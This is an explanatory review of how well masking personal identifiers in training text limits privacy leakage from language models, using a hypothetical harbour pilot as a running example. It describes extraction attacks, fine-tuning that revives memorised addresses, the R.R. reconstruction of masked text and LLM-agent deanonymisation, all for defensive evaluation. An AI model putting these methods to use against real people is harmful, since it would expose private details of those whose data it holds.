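The upper bound is on the number of identifiers that can leak, not on how much masking reduces leakage. For example, an attack might recover 100 of 1,000 identifiers from a model trained without masking. A detector with a recall of 0.95 would miss 50 of the 1,000, and if all 50 leaked, masking would have reduced leakage by only half. A developer who knows only how many identifiers the detector missed can't rule this out.

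What can be extracted also depends on the type of model. Both models in the Swedish study are versions of BERT, which learns to fill in blanked-out words and isn't designed to write long texts. Li and colleagues cite an earlier attempt in which simple methods mostly failed to extract patients' details from a BERT model trained on American hospital records. Evaluators can still test such a model by blanking out identifiers and checking its predictions, and *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling* scores models this way for direct and indirect identifiers. But a low score for a BERT model would not show that a chatbot trained on the same records was safe.

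Some researchers have instead used membership inference, which tests whether an attacker can tell that a particular record was in the training data. Vakili and Dalianis found in earlier work that this attack succeeded about equally often with original and masked text, and concluded that it can't detect the benefit of masking. *De-identification is not enough* (2024) accepts that conclusion but emphasises that a classifier trained on de-identified clinical notes was still vulnerable to membership inference, which could reveal that someone had been a patient.

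Membership inference sometimes detects the effect of masking. Li and colleagues' four versions of the attack scored between 0.95 and 0.98 on the court judgments without masking and between 0.74 and 0.87 with it, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. But these scores are for whole passages, which consist mostly of ordinary words that masking leaves alone, so a developer can't use them to determine how many missed names an attacker could extract.

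### Personal data left in pretraining text

In pretraining studies, by contrast, researchers have measured extraction, but from models trained on unmasked text. Subramani and colleagues tested Pythia models trained on the Pile with its personal data in place. Their results give a rough idea of how often a model will repeat an identifier that a detector misses.

The share of email addresses that models repeated exactly rose with model size to 20 per cent at 2.8 billion parameters, but was no higher at 6.9 billion. Phone numbers showed no clear trend with size. The largest model's answers were about as close to the real identifiers halfway through training as at the end.

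Counting only exact repetition also misses partial leaks. The models were five times as likely to get a phone number's area code right as the whole number, and an area code can indicate where someone lives. Some of the correct area codes must be guesses, since there are only a few hundred and the surrounding text may mention a city.

If a developer had masked the Pile with a detector that finds 99 per cent of email addresses, about 126,000 of the estimated 12.6 million would have remained. If the largest model repeated a fifth of these, the same share as in the test, an attacker who had the text preceding each address could extract about 25,000.

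That estimate is probably too high for addresses that occur many times, because masking would also have removed most of their other copies. For other addresses, it could be too high or too low. Subramani and colleagues sampled only identifiers that their own detector had found, so their sample could not have included Varrow's spelled-out address. Nobody has shown that a model repeats such an address as readily as an ordinary one.

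Evaluators should be able to test extraction directly on models pretrained on masked text. The OLMo models were trained on Dolma, a public dataset whose builders masked personal data with an older set of detectors. Subramani and colleagues chose Pythia over OLMo partly because of this masking. They also report that the older detectors don't recognise American phone numbers with the country code +1, so many of these numbers probably remain in Dolma. An evaluator could search for them and check how many the OLMo models repeat, which would measure the extraction rate of identifiers that a real detector missed. No published study seems to have done this.

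### Leaving one mention of every address

The closest thing to an experiment on recall is a method that deliberately masks only a known share of the mentions. In *Randomized Masked Finetuning*, Joshi and Smith (2025) used 10,000 Enron emails containing 24,480 different email addresses, one of which occurred 879 times. They left the first mention of each address unchanged and replaced every later one with an invented address that kept one part of the original, such as the first name or the domain.

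The emails contained about six addresses each, or about 60,000 mentions in total. The method left 24,480 of these in the text, so it masked about 59 per cent of mentions. Its recall by identifier was zero, because every address still appeared once.

Joshi and Smith fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on the original emails and another on the masked emails. They then gave each model the openings of 16,000 ordinary web pages and searched the output for real addresses. Masking reduced extraction by an average of 81 per cent over the course of training, and by 88 per cent at the end. GPT-Neo, with 1.3 billion parameters, gave similar results.

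Here, masking 59 per cent of the mentions prevented more than 80 per cent of the leakage, so recall by mention was not an upper limit on the share of leakage prevented. This was probably because most of the leaks came from addresses with many copies, as would be expected if an address that appears only once can rarely be extracted and the risk rises steeply with the next few copies.

But the attack was weak. The web pages had nothing to do with Enron, and the models used greedy decoding. Even without masking, the attack recovered only about 75 of the 24,480 addresses on average, compared with about 12 after masking. An attacker with a target's name or preceding text would probably have recovered more from both models, and the Enron test on LLaMA suggests that the gap between them would have narrowed.

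The invented addresses may also have helped because they resemble the real ones, which could lead the model to write a false address where it would otherwise have written a true one. Joshi and Smith also tested a form of deduplication that removes email headers containing repeated addresses. It too aims to leave each address in the text only once, but it reduced extraction by 69 per cent on average, compared with 81 per cent for the invented addresses. Leakage therefore depends on more than the number of remaining mentions.

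The method does not directly protect a person whose address occurs only once, because it leaves that mention in the data. Borkar and colleagues extracted some addresses from GPT-2 XL even though every address in their training data occurred exactly once. Joshi and Smith's average mostly reflects the gain for people whose addresses had been repeated.

Repetition may also matter less in other kinds of text. In the discharge summaries that Szep and colleagues studied, how often a name occurred explained less than 24 per cent of the variation in how often an attack extracted it. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, but the model memorised them only when the researchers made each training step about ten times larger. The researchers suspect that context matters more, along with whether the name helps with the task the model is learning. Reducing the copies of a header name from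 a hundred to one would then prevent little leakage, because such names rarely leaked even with all their copies present.

No published experiment seems to have deliberately varied detection recall and measured extraction at each level. Vakili and colleagues describe earlier Swedish work that masked the same records with detectors of different recall, but that work measured how useful the text remained. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, from October 2026, compares masking with rewriting, but the personal details planted in its training data are not conventional identifiers, so it does not test different levels of recall either.

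Such an experiment would not need a large model. A researcher could plant invented identifiers in a few thousand emails, then mask 80, 90, 95 or 99 per cent of the mentions. Each level would need two versions, one with the missed mentions scattered at random and one with them concentrated on a few people. The researcher would fine-tune a separate model on each version, and another with every planted identifier masked to measure how often an attack succeeds by chance. Attacking every model with one attempt and then with several hundred would show how closely the reduction in leakage follows detection recall, r, and how much the result depends on the attacker.

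## Does masking some people's data change the risk for the rest?

Masking some people's data can make other people's data harder or easier to extract, and the effect can differ from person to person. A language model trained on fewer addresses may leak a smaller share of them, but the leaked addresses may include some that did not leak before. The binomial model of masking captures neither effect because it assumes independence.

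### Training on more addresses

Borkar and colleagues inserted email addresses from the Enron collection into WikiText-2, a small set of Wikipedia articles, so that each address occurred exactly once. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on the combined text. They repeated parts of the work with Gemma 2B, Llama 3 8B, and smaller versions of GPT-2, and with transcripts of congressional hearings in place of Wikipedia.

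To attack a model, the researchers gave it 25,000 ten-token openings taken at random from web pages, let it continue each one, and searched the output for addresses from its training text. Before fine-tuning, the same openings had produced none of these addresses.

The main comparison used ten training sets. The first contained a random tenth of the addresses, the second added another tenth, and so on up to the full list. A separate model was trained on each set, with three passes through the text. When tokens were sampled from the forty most likely at each step, the model trained on half the addresses leaked 57 of them, and the model trained on all of them leaked 283.

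Doubling the number of addresses brought the number of leaks to 283, compared with about 114 if every address had its own fixed risk. Of the 283 leaked addresses, 141 belonged to the first half, so the same addresses leaked about two and a half times as often when the model had also trained on other people's. For the first tenth of the list, leaks rose from 5 to 39.

In 41 of 45 comparisons between two models, the one trained on the larger dataset leaked more of the shared addresses. The comparisons reuse the same ten models, so they are weaker evidence than 45 separate experiments would be. But the trend also appeared with Gemma 2B and with the congressional hearings.

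Read in reverse, this is close to an experiment on detection recall. Suppose a detector finds a random half of the addresses and the developer deletes them. The model trained on half the list then represents a model trained on the cleaned text, and the model trained on the full list represents one trained without any protection. The table applies the formula for leakage reduction to the published counts.

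| Share of addresses found and deleted | Leakage reduction, random sampling | Leakage reduction, greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

Against random sampling, the reduction in leakage exceeds recall in every row of the table, so recall is a lower bound on the reduction. The addresses that stayed in the text also leaked less often. With nine tenths of the list removed, the remaining tenth leaked at less than a fifth of the rate for the full list.

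Against greedy decoding, the reduction roughly equals recall. The full model leaked only 24 addresses under that attack, so the small differences in the last column mean little. But the extra protection for missed addresses, which is large in the middle column, seems to be absent here.

One possible explanation is that a model trained on more addresses writes addresses more often, even when the prompt is an ordinary web page, so each address it has memorised has more chances to appear. If this is the main reason, broad masking protects missed addresses mostly from attackers who are looking for any address at all. It would help Ilse Varrow much less against someone who types "harbour pilot, Skerrow", since an address would naturally follow that prompt. This experiment used only untargeted prompts, so it can't confirm or rule out this explanation.

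### Taking addresses out

Borkar and colleagues also tested the effect of removing addresses. They attacked a fine-tuned model with greedy decoding, deleted every address that leaked, fine-tuned the original GPT-2 XL again on the remaining data, and repeated the attack with the same 25,000 prompts. Addresses that had not leaked the first time now leaked. They deleted those too, and after four rounds of deletion the prompts extracted no more addresses, although different prompts or random sampling might still have found some.

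Deleting exactly the addresses that leak is unlike masking, because a detector doesn't predict which addresses a model will memorise. In a second version of the test, which is closer to masking, Borkar and colleagues deleted a random tenth of the addresses, retrained the model, and again found that some previously safe addresses leaked.

Retraining alone could produce new leaks by chance. Two training runs on identical text can give slightly different models, because graphics processors do not always do arithmetic in the same order. To check this, Borkar and colleagues trained five more models on the unchanged text and attacked them with the same prompts. In all five comparisons, the models retrained after a deletion leaked more new addresses than those retrained on unchanged text.

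Some of the new leaks may come from shifts in the training text rather than from the absence of particular addresses. Borkar and colleagues joined the passages end to end and cut the text into blocks of 128 tokens, so deleting one address would shift the start of every later block. The five control models trained on the original blocks, which had no such shift. A control that deleted ordinary words of the same length would separate the two effects.

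The proposed explanation is that the newly leaked addresses were already close to leaking. Borkar and colleagues measured how predictable each address was to the first model. The addresses that leaked only after a deletion were about as predictable as those that leaked at the start, and more predictable than those that never leaked.

Suppose, for example, that after some prompt the first model gives a colleague's address a probability of 0.30 and Varrow's address 0.28. With greedy decoding, the model outputs the colleague's address every time. If the developer deletes the colleague's address from the training data and retrains, Varrow's becomes the most probable, even if the new model has stored it no more strongly than the first did.

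On this account, Varrow was never safe, because an attacker who sampled at random would have obtained her address from the first model within a few attempts. The deletion changed which address a weak attack reveals, but it may not have changed what a strong attack could reveal. The deletion tests used only greedy decoding, so nobody knows how many of the new leaks could already have been extracted from the first model by random sampling.

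### The onion effect in image classifiers

The idea comes from research on programs that label pictures. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) trained 200,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training images, and used membership inference to measure how exposed each picture was.

When the attack was set to misidentify only one in 10,000 pictures that were not in the training data, it recognised 1.5 per cent of the training pictures. Most of the successes came from a small group of unusual or mislabelled pictures. The attack recognised 0.1 per cent of the 45,000 pictures outside the most exposed 5,000.

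When Carlini and colleagues deleted those 5,000 pictures and retrained the model, the rate dropped to 0.6 per cent, not the expected 0.1 per cent. The total risk fell by more than half, but the remaining pictures were about six times as exposed as before. The effect gets its name because removing one layer of exposed pictures uncovers another.

They compare this with the support vector machine, an older kind of classifier that draws a boundary between two classes. The boundary's position depends only on the examples nearest to it, so it reveals information only about those examples. If they are deleted, the next nearest examples determine the boundary instead.

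Measurement noise does not explain the effect, because exposure scores from two separate sets of 100,000 models agreed almost perfectly. A limited capacity for memorising does not explain it either. If it did, adding 5,000 unrelated pictures with random labels should have filled the space left by the deleted ones, but these additions had little effect on the remaining pictures.

A few of the deleted pictures accounted for much of the effect. For ten of the pictures that became most exposed, deleting all 5,000 had raised the attacker's advantage over guessing from 0.42 to 0.80 on average. Deleting only the 25 most influential pictures for each one produced more than half of that rise. An unusual picture seems to stand out less when the collection contains a few others like it.

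When Carlini and colleagues deleted 5,000 pictures at random, the attack on the rest worked about as well as before. Like random deletion, ordinary masking doesn't single out the identifiers that are easiest to extract, so the image experiments alone would suggest that it exposes nobody new. The random deletions from GPT-2 XL's training text suggest the opposite. But the two studies measured different things, since recognising a training picture is much easier than making a model write out an address.

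In an earlier paper, *What can we learn from Data Leakage and Unlearning for Law?*, Borkar (2023) looked for the effect in a language model. He fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on Wikipedia text with 6,523 Enron email addresses added, then used it to generate 2,000 texts, which contained 44 of the addresses. After he deleted those 44 from the training data and fine-tuned again, the new model leaked 20 addresses that the first had not.

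This test did not control for chance. The model sampled its words at random, so another 2,000 texts from the first model would probably have contained some of the 20 addresses too. However, the 20 addresses also became more predictable to the model after the deletion. Random sampling cannot explain that change, but differences between training runs might.

### Fewer leaks, but different people

Training on more addresses makes the others leak more in total. Removing addresses makes some of the remaining ones leak, even though total leakage can still fall.

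The ten training sets of Borkar and colleagues show how removing a random tenth of the addresses affects the number that leak among the rest. Under random sampling, the model trained on all the addresses leaked 251 of the remaining nine tenths, and the model trained without the removed tenth leaked 216. Under greedy decoding, the counts were 21 and 16. The remaining addresses therefore leaked less as a group, though a few could still have leaked for the first time, as long as more of them stopped leaking.

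Borkar's earlier experiment shows the same thing. In the first test, 44 addresses leaked. After he deleted them, 20 addresses leaked in the second test, a reduction of 55 per cent. The deletion completely protected the first 44 people from that model, but the 20 addresses belonged to other people and had not leaked in the first test.

A leakage reduction of 0.55 is correct for the list as a whole but does not describe any of those 64 people. If Varrow is among the 20, the improvement in the developer's summary does not help her. An earlier test could not have warned her either. Carlini and colleagues point out that a privacy test holds only for the exact data the model was trained on, because removing a few other people's data can turn a low risk into a high one.

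The same warning applies to q, the extraction rate for missed identifiers, because q depends partly on which identifiers the detector caught. If a developer measured q on text masked by a detector with a recall of 0.80 and then switched to one with a recall of 0.95, multiplying the old q by the new number of misses would give a rough forecast at best. The random-sampling figures suggest the forecast would be too high, because the remaining identifiers become safer as more of the others are removed. For particular people, it could be too high or too low.

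All of these experiments deleted data, and Borkar and colleagues did not test placeholders. A model trained on masked text may write a placeholder where the colleague's address used to be. Greedy decoding would then still not reveal Varrow's address, although repeated random sampling could. So masking might produce fewer new leaks than deletion in a test that uses greedy decoding, without making the people concerned any safer from an attacker who samples repeatedly.

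### How later training can bring out earlier data

Other people's data can also affect a person's risk after the model has trained on that person's data. Borkar and colleagues saved a copy of their model after every tenth of a pass through the training text and attacked each copy. Some addresses did not leak from the copy saved just after the model trained on them, but did leak from a later one. They call this assisted memorisation, and in their tests it accounted for up to a third of all memorisation. It was less common in smaller models.

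Later training text seems to make an address more likely to leak when the text resembles the address. Borkar and colleagues identified 177 addresses that began to leak later in training. For each one, they went back to the copy of the model saved before the leak began, removed text that overlapped with the address from the next stretch of training, such as other addresses with the same name, and repeated that stretch. Only 10 of the 177 addresses still leaked.

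Overlap may not fully explain that result. In another test, the later text was replaced with completely fresh text, seven times for each of four such addresses. The addresses leaked in only about 36 per cent of these trials. Changing the later text can therefore stop many addresses from leaking, even if the developer doesn't target the overlap. Removing the overlap was considerably more effective, stopping 94 per cent from leaking compared with about 64 per cent in the trials with fresh text, though four addresses are a small sample.

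Borkar and colleagues also built a simple statistical model to predict which addresses sharing a first name would leak later. About 94 per cent of the addresses it flagged did leak, and it flagged 87 per cent of those that leaked. The most useful predictor was the number of pairs of neighbouring tokens an address shared with the newly added text.

This gives masking a second way to protect the identifiers it misses. If the detector catches most addresses, masking also removes most of the fragments that could help the model reproduce the rest. An address of the form ilse.varrow@postmole.example would benefit, because it shares pieces with the address of every other Ilse and every other employee. Varrow's real address would benefit less, because hardly anyone else's contains "quillback", but for the same reason it was less at risk from this effect before masking.

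The choice of replacement could matter here too. A neutral placeholder would remove those fragments, but the invented addresses that Joshi and Smith used put them back in new combinations. Total extraction still fell, so any such effect was too small to cancel the benefit. But Joshi and Smith reported only totals, which don't show whether some people became newly exposed.

Assisted memorisation also means that masking a fine-tuning set can't make up for personal data missed in the pretraining text. Borkar had a fine-tuned GPT-2 generate text freely and found what appeared to be a real phone number, along with other details that were not in the fine-tuning data but were easy to find online. The model had most likely memorised them in pretraining. A company could mask its own emails perfectly and still deploy a model that leaks identifiers another detector missed before pretraining.

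### Deliberate revival

An attacker who can fine-tune a model may be able to bring out such data on purpose. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sleeping Secrets* on six open models with up to 4 billion parameters. They first trained the models on 3,000 pairs of names and Enron email addresses, then on Wikipedia text, after which the models produced fewer of 100 test addresses when asked. Finally, they fine-tuned the models on answers the models had generated themselves, without supplying any real addresses.

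After fine-tuning, the models gave between 6 and 21 more test addresses correctly out of 100. GPT-2 Medium gained the most, rising from 42 to 63. It still gained about 15 when the fine-tuning used data about invented people only and the generated text contained none of the correct answers.

To test whether fine-tuning had only made the model better at guessing, Li and colleagues applied the same changes to a matching model that had never trained on the 100 addresses. That model got 13 right both before and after the changes. Those 13 were presumably guesses, which were easy because the researchers had derived the names from the addresses. The first model's gain must therefore have depended on its earlier training.

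The attack failed on addresses with no connection to the name. In one test, Li and colleagues paired invented people with random twelve-character strings. The model at first recalled 95 of 100 pairs. After the Wikipedia training it recalled one, and the attack recovered none of the others. With an earlier version of the attack, it recalled two instead of one. The effect was also weak for addresses outside Enron's domain, where an earlier version raised the average only from 46 to 46.7.

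These limits suggest that the attack does not restore arbitrary strings. It may strengthen the general pattern that links names to addresses, which is enough to complete a partly remembered address. Varrow's real address would probably stay hidden, as the random strings did, because it isn't based on her name. An address made from her name might be recovered. Phone numbers and account numbers have no link to a name either, so they should also be hard to recover, although Li and colleagues did not test them.

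Explicit unlearning also resisted the attack better than ordinary further training did. When Li and colleagues used a method designed to suppress the test addresses, the attack extracted almost no additional addresses, whether the model still produced 71 of them or only 32. They tested only one unlearning method on one model.

The experiment probably overstates the danger for a typical missed identifier. Its models were trained on the pairs to memorise them, whereas a detector with good recall usually leaves only a few mentions in a very large text. The attacker must also be able to fine-tune the model and read its token probabilities, which anyone who downloads an open model can do but most users of a commercial chatbot cannot. A developer who plans to release a model's weights should therefore repeat the extraction test after some ordinary fine-tuning, because versions that others fine-tune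 may leak addresses that the original did not.

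## What can leak even if every listed identifier is found?

A detector can find every identifier on its list and still leave text that identifies people, because no list covers everything people write about themselves. Language models can also infer facts that the text never states, and they have sometimes learned a person's name from other text. Only some of these leaks are extraction, in which a model repeats something it memorized from the text the developer tried to mask.

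### Types of data that are not on the list

Developers sometimes leave types of identifier off the list on purpose. *Data Anonymization for Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model Fine-Tuning on Call Transcripts* (Zhang, Paling and colleagues, 2024) describes how the phone software company Dialpad masked business call transcripts before fine-tuning a model on them. Dialpad used Google's detector but switched off gender, ethnic group, date and time because these types produced too many false alarms. Even if the detector had found every identifier of the remaining types, a phrase like "the Korean woman who rang on Tuesday morning" would have stayed in the text.

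Some types of data are so broad that they include both details that identify a speaker and details that don't. A caller who mentions owning an iPhone reveals little, but one selling their own firm's product may be easy to trace. Both mention a product, so Dialpad's annotators had to judge each missed product or organisation by its connection to the speaker. They also scored each type of data from 0 to 5 for residual risk. A name or passport number scores 5, and a company name or home city scores 2 or 3.

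Other details fit no type at all. In the archive of Ilse Varrow's employer, a colleague might mention "the pilot with the burn scar" or "whoever was on the bridge when the grain ship hit the pier". People can describe an appearance or an event in endless ways, so a developer cannot add them all to the list. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argues more generally that no specification could tell software what to remove from free text, because whether something is private depends on its context. It accepts that masking lowers the risk, though by an unknown amount, and warns that masking enough to be safe could remove nearly all the text.

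Removing every such detail would also defeat the purpose of keeping the text. Li and Li (2026) point out in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* that the details that help identify people in interviews are often the ones that make the interviews worth analysing.

### Facts that identify someone only in combination

Suppose the detector has masked every name, phone number and address in an email about Varrow:

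> NAME is a harbour pilot in Skerrow. She was on the bridge the night the grain ship hit the north pier, and she was off work for four months afterwards with panic attacks. You can reach her on PHONE.

No single remaining fact identifies her. Even on the night of the collision, the ship's officers were on the bridge too. With invented but plausible numbers, the facts narrow the possibilities like this:

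| What a reader knows | People who fit |
|---|---|
| Lives in Skerrow | 8,000 |
| Works as a harbour pilot | 400 |
| Harbour pilot in Skerrow | 6 |
| Female harbour pilot in Skerrow | 2 |
| Female harbour pilot in Skerrow, on the bridge during the collision | 1 |

A reader who finds a news report of the accident can name the person in the last row. The reader then knows that this person had panic attacks, which the report probably didn't mention.

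A few facts can be enough to pick out a person's record, even when some are slightly wrong. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with film ratings by 1,000 anonymous Netflix customers. The attacker knew a few of one customer's ratings, with some of the stars and dates altered, and had to find that customer's record. A conventional matching program succeeded 56 per cent of the time with two ratings, 91 per cent with four and 98 per cent with eight. With two ratings, GPT-5 succeeded 79 per cent of the time and Claude 4.5 53 per cent.

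An attacker who knows a few facts about a person can find that person's record even after it has been masked. In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) used Microsoft's Azure tool for personal data to mask descriptions of patients from American medical exam questions. They then gave a search program three random facts about a patient, reworded from the original. The program found the right record 79 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent before masking.

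After masking, the attacker's success rate was 62 per cent with the first three facts in a record, which often include age, sex and main complaint, and 82 per cent with the last three, which are more often things like laboratory results. The two rates were almost equal before masking, so the tool had probably removed some of the familiar facts and left the unusual ones.

Xin and colleagues estimate that 74 per cent of the information in the original records was still available after masking. The figure was only 85 per cent without masking, because the search program sometimes picks the wrong record, so the masking tool removed little. Exam questions rarely name the patient, so they probably contained few of the identifiers the tool was designed to find. The result is therefore a reasonable test of what remains once the listed identifiers are gone.

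### Language models that put a name to masked text

A language model that can search the web can now put a name to a masked record in minutes, a task that used to take a skilled investigator hours. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) removed names, usernames and personal links from summaries of posts by 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News. Their system then correctly named 226 of the users and gave a wrong name for 25. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

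In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tested how much masking helps against such attacks. They generated 822 interviews from the public web pages of real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, and removed the direct identifiers. The five best model configurations each named the right person in 47 to 48 per cent of the interviews.

Wen and Li then ran Presidio on 143 interviews in which at least one of twelve configurations had already identified the right person. The average success rate fell from 75.1 to 62.0 per cent, and at least one configuration still identified the right person in 85.3 per cent of the interviews. Presidio changed only 0.42 per cent of the characters because most of the clues were ordinary phrases, such as a job mentioned with a project and a period of time. When a language model replaced the identifying details with plausible false ones, the average success rate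 fell to 34.2 per cent, although only 0.85 per cent of the characters changed. Some of the attacking models treated the resulting contradictions as transcription errors and still identified the right person.

These success rates greatly overstate the risk to an average person. Everyone in the interviews had a public web page, and the Hacker News users had all linked to their LinkedIn profiles, so neither group was trying to hide. Wen and Li also tried to identify the people in 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published with identifying details removed, and 43 matches (3.4 per cent) passed their checks. Lermen and colleagues focused on 33 scientists in the same collection who had discussed their past research, and apparently identified nine of them. Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm either count, because the true names are not public.

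All these attackers already have the masked text. A model trained on that text creates the same risk only if it has memorised a passage and reproduces it for someone who has never seen it. If a model trained on the masked archive reproduced the email about Varrow, a stranger could search the web for the collision and find her name. None of these studies measured how often a model reproduces such a passage and a reader then identifies the person.

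### Facts that nobody wrote down

A text can also reveal things that its author never stated. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who complains about getting stuck at a junction "waiting for a hook turn". Although the comment contains no place name for a detector to find, GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual turn.

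Staab and colleagues collected 520 Reddit profiles and labelled eight attributes by hand, including age, income, location and occupation. GPT-4's first guess at an attribute was right 85.5 per cent of the time. They then masked the comments with another Azure tool, which removed the places, ages, organisations and other details it detected. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86 to 55 per cent.

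Some of that 55 per cent may come from place names that the tool missed, so the figure could be lower with perfect recall. The difficulty ratings help to separate the effect of missed names from that of indirect clues. For attributes that the human labellers found easiest, usually because the text stated them, masking lowered accuracy from 85.0 to 43.9 per cent. For the hardest, accuracy fell only from 69.2 to 61.5 per cent, as one would expect if GPT-4 was relying on indirect clues, but there were fewer than two dozen such cases.

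*GRASP* (2026), a later comparison of anonymisation methods, also found that Azure's rule-based tool barely reduced attribute inference. Such inference does not always require a large model. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) used simple classifiers to predict traits such as gender, country and personality type from Reddit comments. The classifiers often beat a naive guess, although the results varied widely with the trait and the forum.

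Writing or speaking style can also reveal information about a person. In *SPARC*, Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues (2026) gave language models pairs of podcast transcripts and asked whether the same person was speaking. They measured the equal error rate, the error rate when a model is set to wrongly accept different speakers as often as it wrongly rejects the same one. Guessing gives 50 per cent. On transcripts from different episodes, the two best models had equal error rates between 25 and 29 per cent. They were also somewhat better than chance at telling whether two speakers had the same sex or a similar accent, but barely better at telling whether they were of similar age.

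An attacker who compared one transcript with those of 1,000 strangers at that setting would wrongly accept at least 250 of them as matches. Style alone therefore narrows a search without identifying anyone, but it could add to other clues. The best models lost the most accuracy when they had only about fifty words from the unknown speaker.

This attack doesn't depend on the model having memorised the text. Staab and colleagues checked whether the models had memorised the Reddit comments and found almost nothing beyond a few common links and quotations. The attacker gives the text to any capable model, so the risk would be the same if nobody had trained a model on it.

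### What the model learned elsewhere

A model may also have learned about Varrow from text that her employer's detector never processed. Wen and Li turned off web search for four of their models, and three of them, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash, still named the right person in 15 to 28 per cent of the interviews. The interviews were newly written, so the names must have come from pretraining. The fourth model, GPT-4.1 Mini, named the right person in only 2.8 per cent. Private people with little about them online would presumably be much harder to name.

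The model can also combine this knowledge with what it learns from a masked fine-tuning set. Suppose a model was pretrained on a news report that named Varrow as the pilot in the collision, and her employer then fine-tunes it on the masked email. A question about the pilot in the Skerrow accident could then reveal both her name, learned in pretraining, and her panic attacks, learned from the archive.

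Personal data can also leak from unmasked documents that a model retrieves while answering. An assistant that can search the staff directory can give out Varrow's phone number without having memorised it. A better detector for the training text would not prevent this, so the employer needs to control who can search the directory.

### Filling in the blanks of a masked release

Some developers train on the original text and mask only the copy that they publish or share. An attacker who has that copy can use the model to restore the masked text. In *R.R.*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four open models on the original text of European court judgments, Enron emails and synthetic documents from a privacy competition. They then attacked each model with Presidio-masked copies of the same text.

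The attack has two steps. The attacker first gives the model a whole masked text and asks it to repeat the text with the blanks filled in. Forty attempts for each blank produce a set of candidates. The attacker then puts each candidate in the blank and calculates

score = L ÷ (L₀ + b) − 1

Here L measures how improbable the candidate and the words after it are under the fine-tuned model, averaged over the tokens. L₀ is the same measure for the public model the developer started from, and b is a constant chosen for each type of model. The candidate with the lowest score is selected.

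Suppose the candidates for a town are New York and Skerrow. The fine-tuned model gives them values of 1.8 and 2.0, so New York looks slightly better on L alone. But the public model gives them 2.0 and 5.0, so fine-tuning made Skerrow far more probable and hardly changed the probability of New York. With b set to 2, New York scores −0.55 and Skerrow −0.71, so the attacker chooses Skerrow.

The table shows the share of blanks that the attack filled correctly in the largest model and one of the smaller ones, alongside results for the older reconstruction method of Lukas and colleagues.

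| Text | Llama 3.1 8B, older method | Llama 3.1 8B, R.R. | Phi-3.5 Mini, older method | Phi-3.5 Mini, R.R. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court judgments | 13.2% | 25.7% | 4.3% | 11.1% |
| Enron emails | 19.1% | 33.3% | 5.7% | 16.7% |
| Synthetic documents | 11.7% | 28.9% | 7.4% | 22.1% |

Most of the improvement came from having the model repeat the whole text, which lets it use the words on both sides of each blank. For Llama 3.1 8B, comparing the scores with the public model's added less than half a percentage point. Some of the correct answers must be guesses. The attack did better on places than on people's names, and Meng and colleagues suspect this is because a few large cities appear so often.

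Meng and colleagues tested only attackers who had a masked copy of the text and could query a model trained on the original. Their conclusion that "scrubbed training data is not safe" holds in that situation, but it doesn't show that masking before training fails. If a model is trained on the masked text instead of the original, that text contains a placeholder in place of Varrow's name, so the model can produce the name only by guessing or from other training data. The success rates in the table are therefore estimates of e, the extraction rate without masking, for a well-informed attacker.

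Furukawa and Oprea's attacks with masked records also depend on the models having trained on the unmasked versions. Keeping the masked copy secret would have helped only a little. Fine-tuning raised the attacker's success at guessing email addresses within five guesses by 6.7 percentage points when the attacker had the whole masked record, and by 4.8 points when the attacker had only the patient's name and a summary of their symptoms in at most two sentences.

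### Which leaks affect the ceiling

The ceiling claim covers only extraction from a trained model. Inferring someone's home town from their vocabulary, or naming the author of a published transcript, can do serious harm, but neither is extraction. In an extraction test, correct inferences would count as lucky guesses. Masking with a recall of 1.00 could therefore leave both risks almost unchanged without contradicting the claim.

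Unlisted types affect the claim if r is meant to cover all the identifiers in the text. Suppose a corpus has 600 identifiers of listed types and 400 of unlisted types, each mentioned once. A detector that finds every identifier of a listed type has an r of 0.60, even if its developer reports 1.00. If both groups are equally extractable, masking reduces leakage by 60 per cent. If an attack can extract 10 per cent of the listed identifiers but only 1 per cent of the unlisted ones, it recovers 64 identifiers without masking and 4 with it, a reduction of 94 per cent. The reported recall of 1.00 therefore overstates the reduction in both cases, but the reduction can also exceed the true recall of 0.60.

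Whether a combination of details counts as a leak depends on what the evaluator measures. If the evaluator counts only names, numbers and addresses, measured leakage can fall to zero while the model still repeats the email about the collision. If the evaluator counts people an attacker can name from the model's output, Varrow is still exposed, and masking has given her no protection.

Knowledge from elsewhere limits masking even when the list is complete. Let c be the rate at which an attack still recovers identifiers that the detector caught, because the model learned them from other text. If each identifier has a single mention and the missed ones leak at the old rate, e, then

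leakage reduction = r × (1 − c ÷ e)

With e at 10 per cent and c at 2 per cent, a detector with a recall of 0.95 reduces leakage by 76 per cent, and a perfect one by 80 per cent. In both cases the reduction is smaller than r, which is consistent with the claim that r is an upper limit but not with the common assumption that masking reduces leakage by r. To reduce the remaining leakage, the developer would have to mask the other text as well or start from a different model.

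## What protects the identifiers that a detector misses?

The surest protection for missed identifiers is to add noise during training, so that no single record has much effect on the model. This is the only method here with a mathematical guarantee, but it makes the model noticeably less accurate. Developers can also replace the identifiers they do find with invented ones, so that an attacker has trouble recognising the real ones that remain. They can also try to stop the trained model from writing personal data.

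### Limiting the effect of any one record

Training involves some chance, and a training method is differentially private if adding or removing one record barely changes the odds of any outcome. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) gives the standard definition. For any two datasets that differ in one record, and any set of outcomes,

chance of the outcome with the record ≤ e^ε × chance without it + δ

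The guarantee is stronger when the number ε (epsilon) is smaller. The number δ (delta) is an extra allowance in the guarantee, usually far below one in a thousand.

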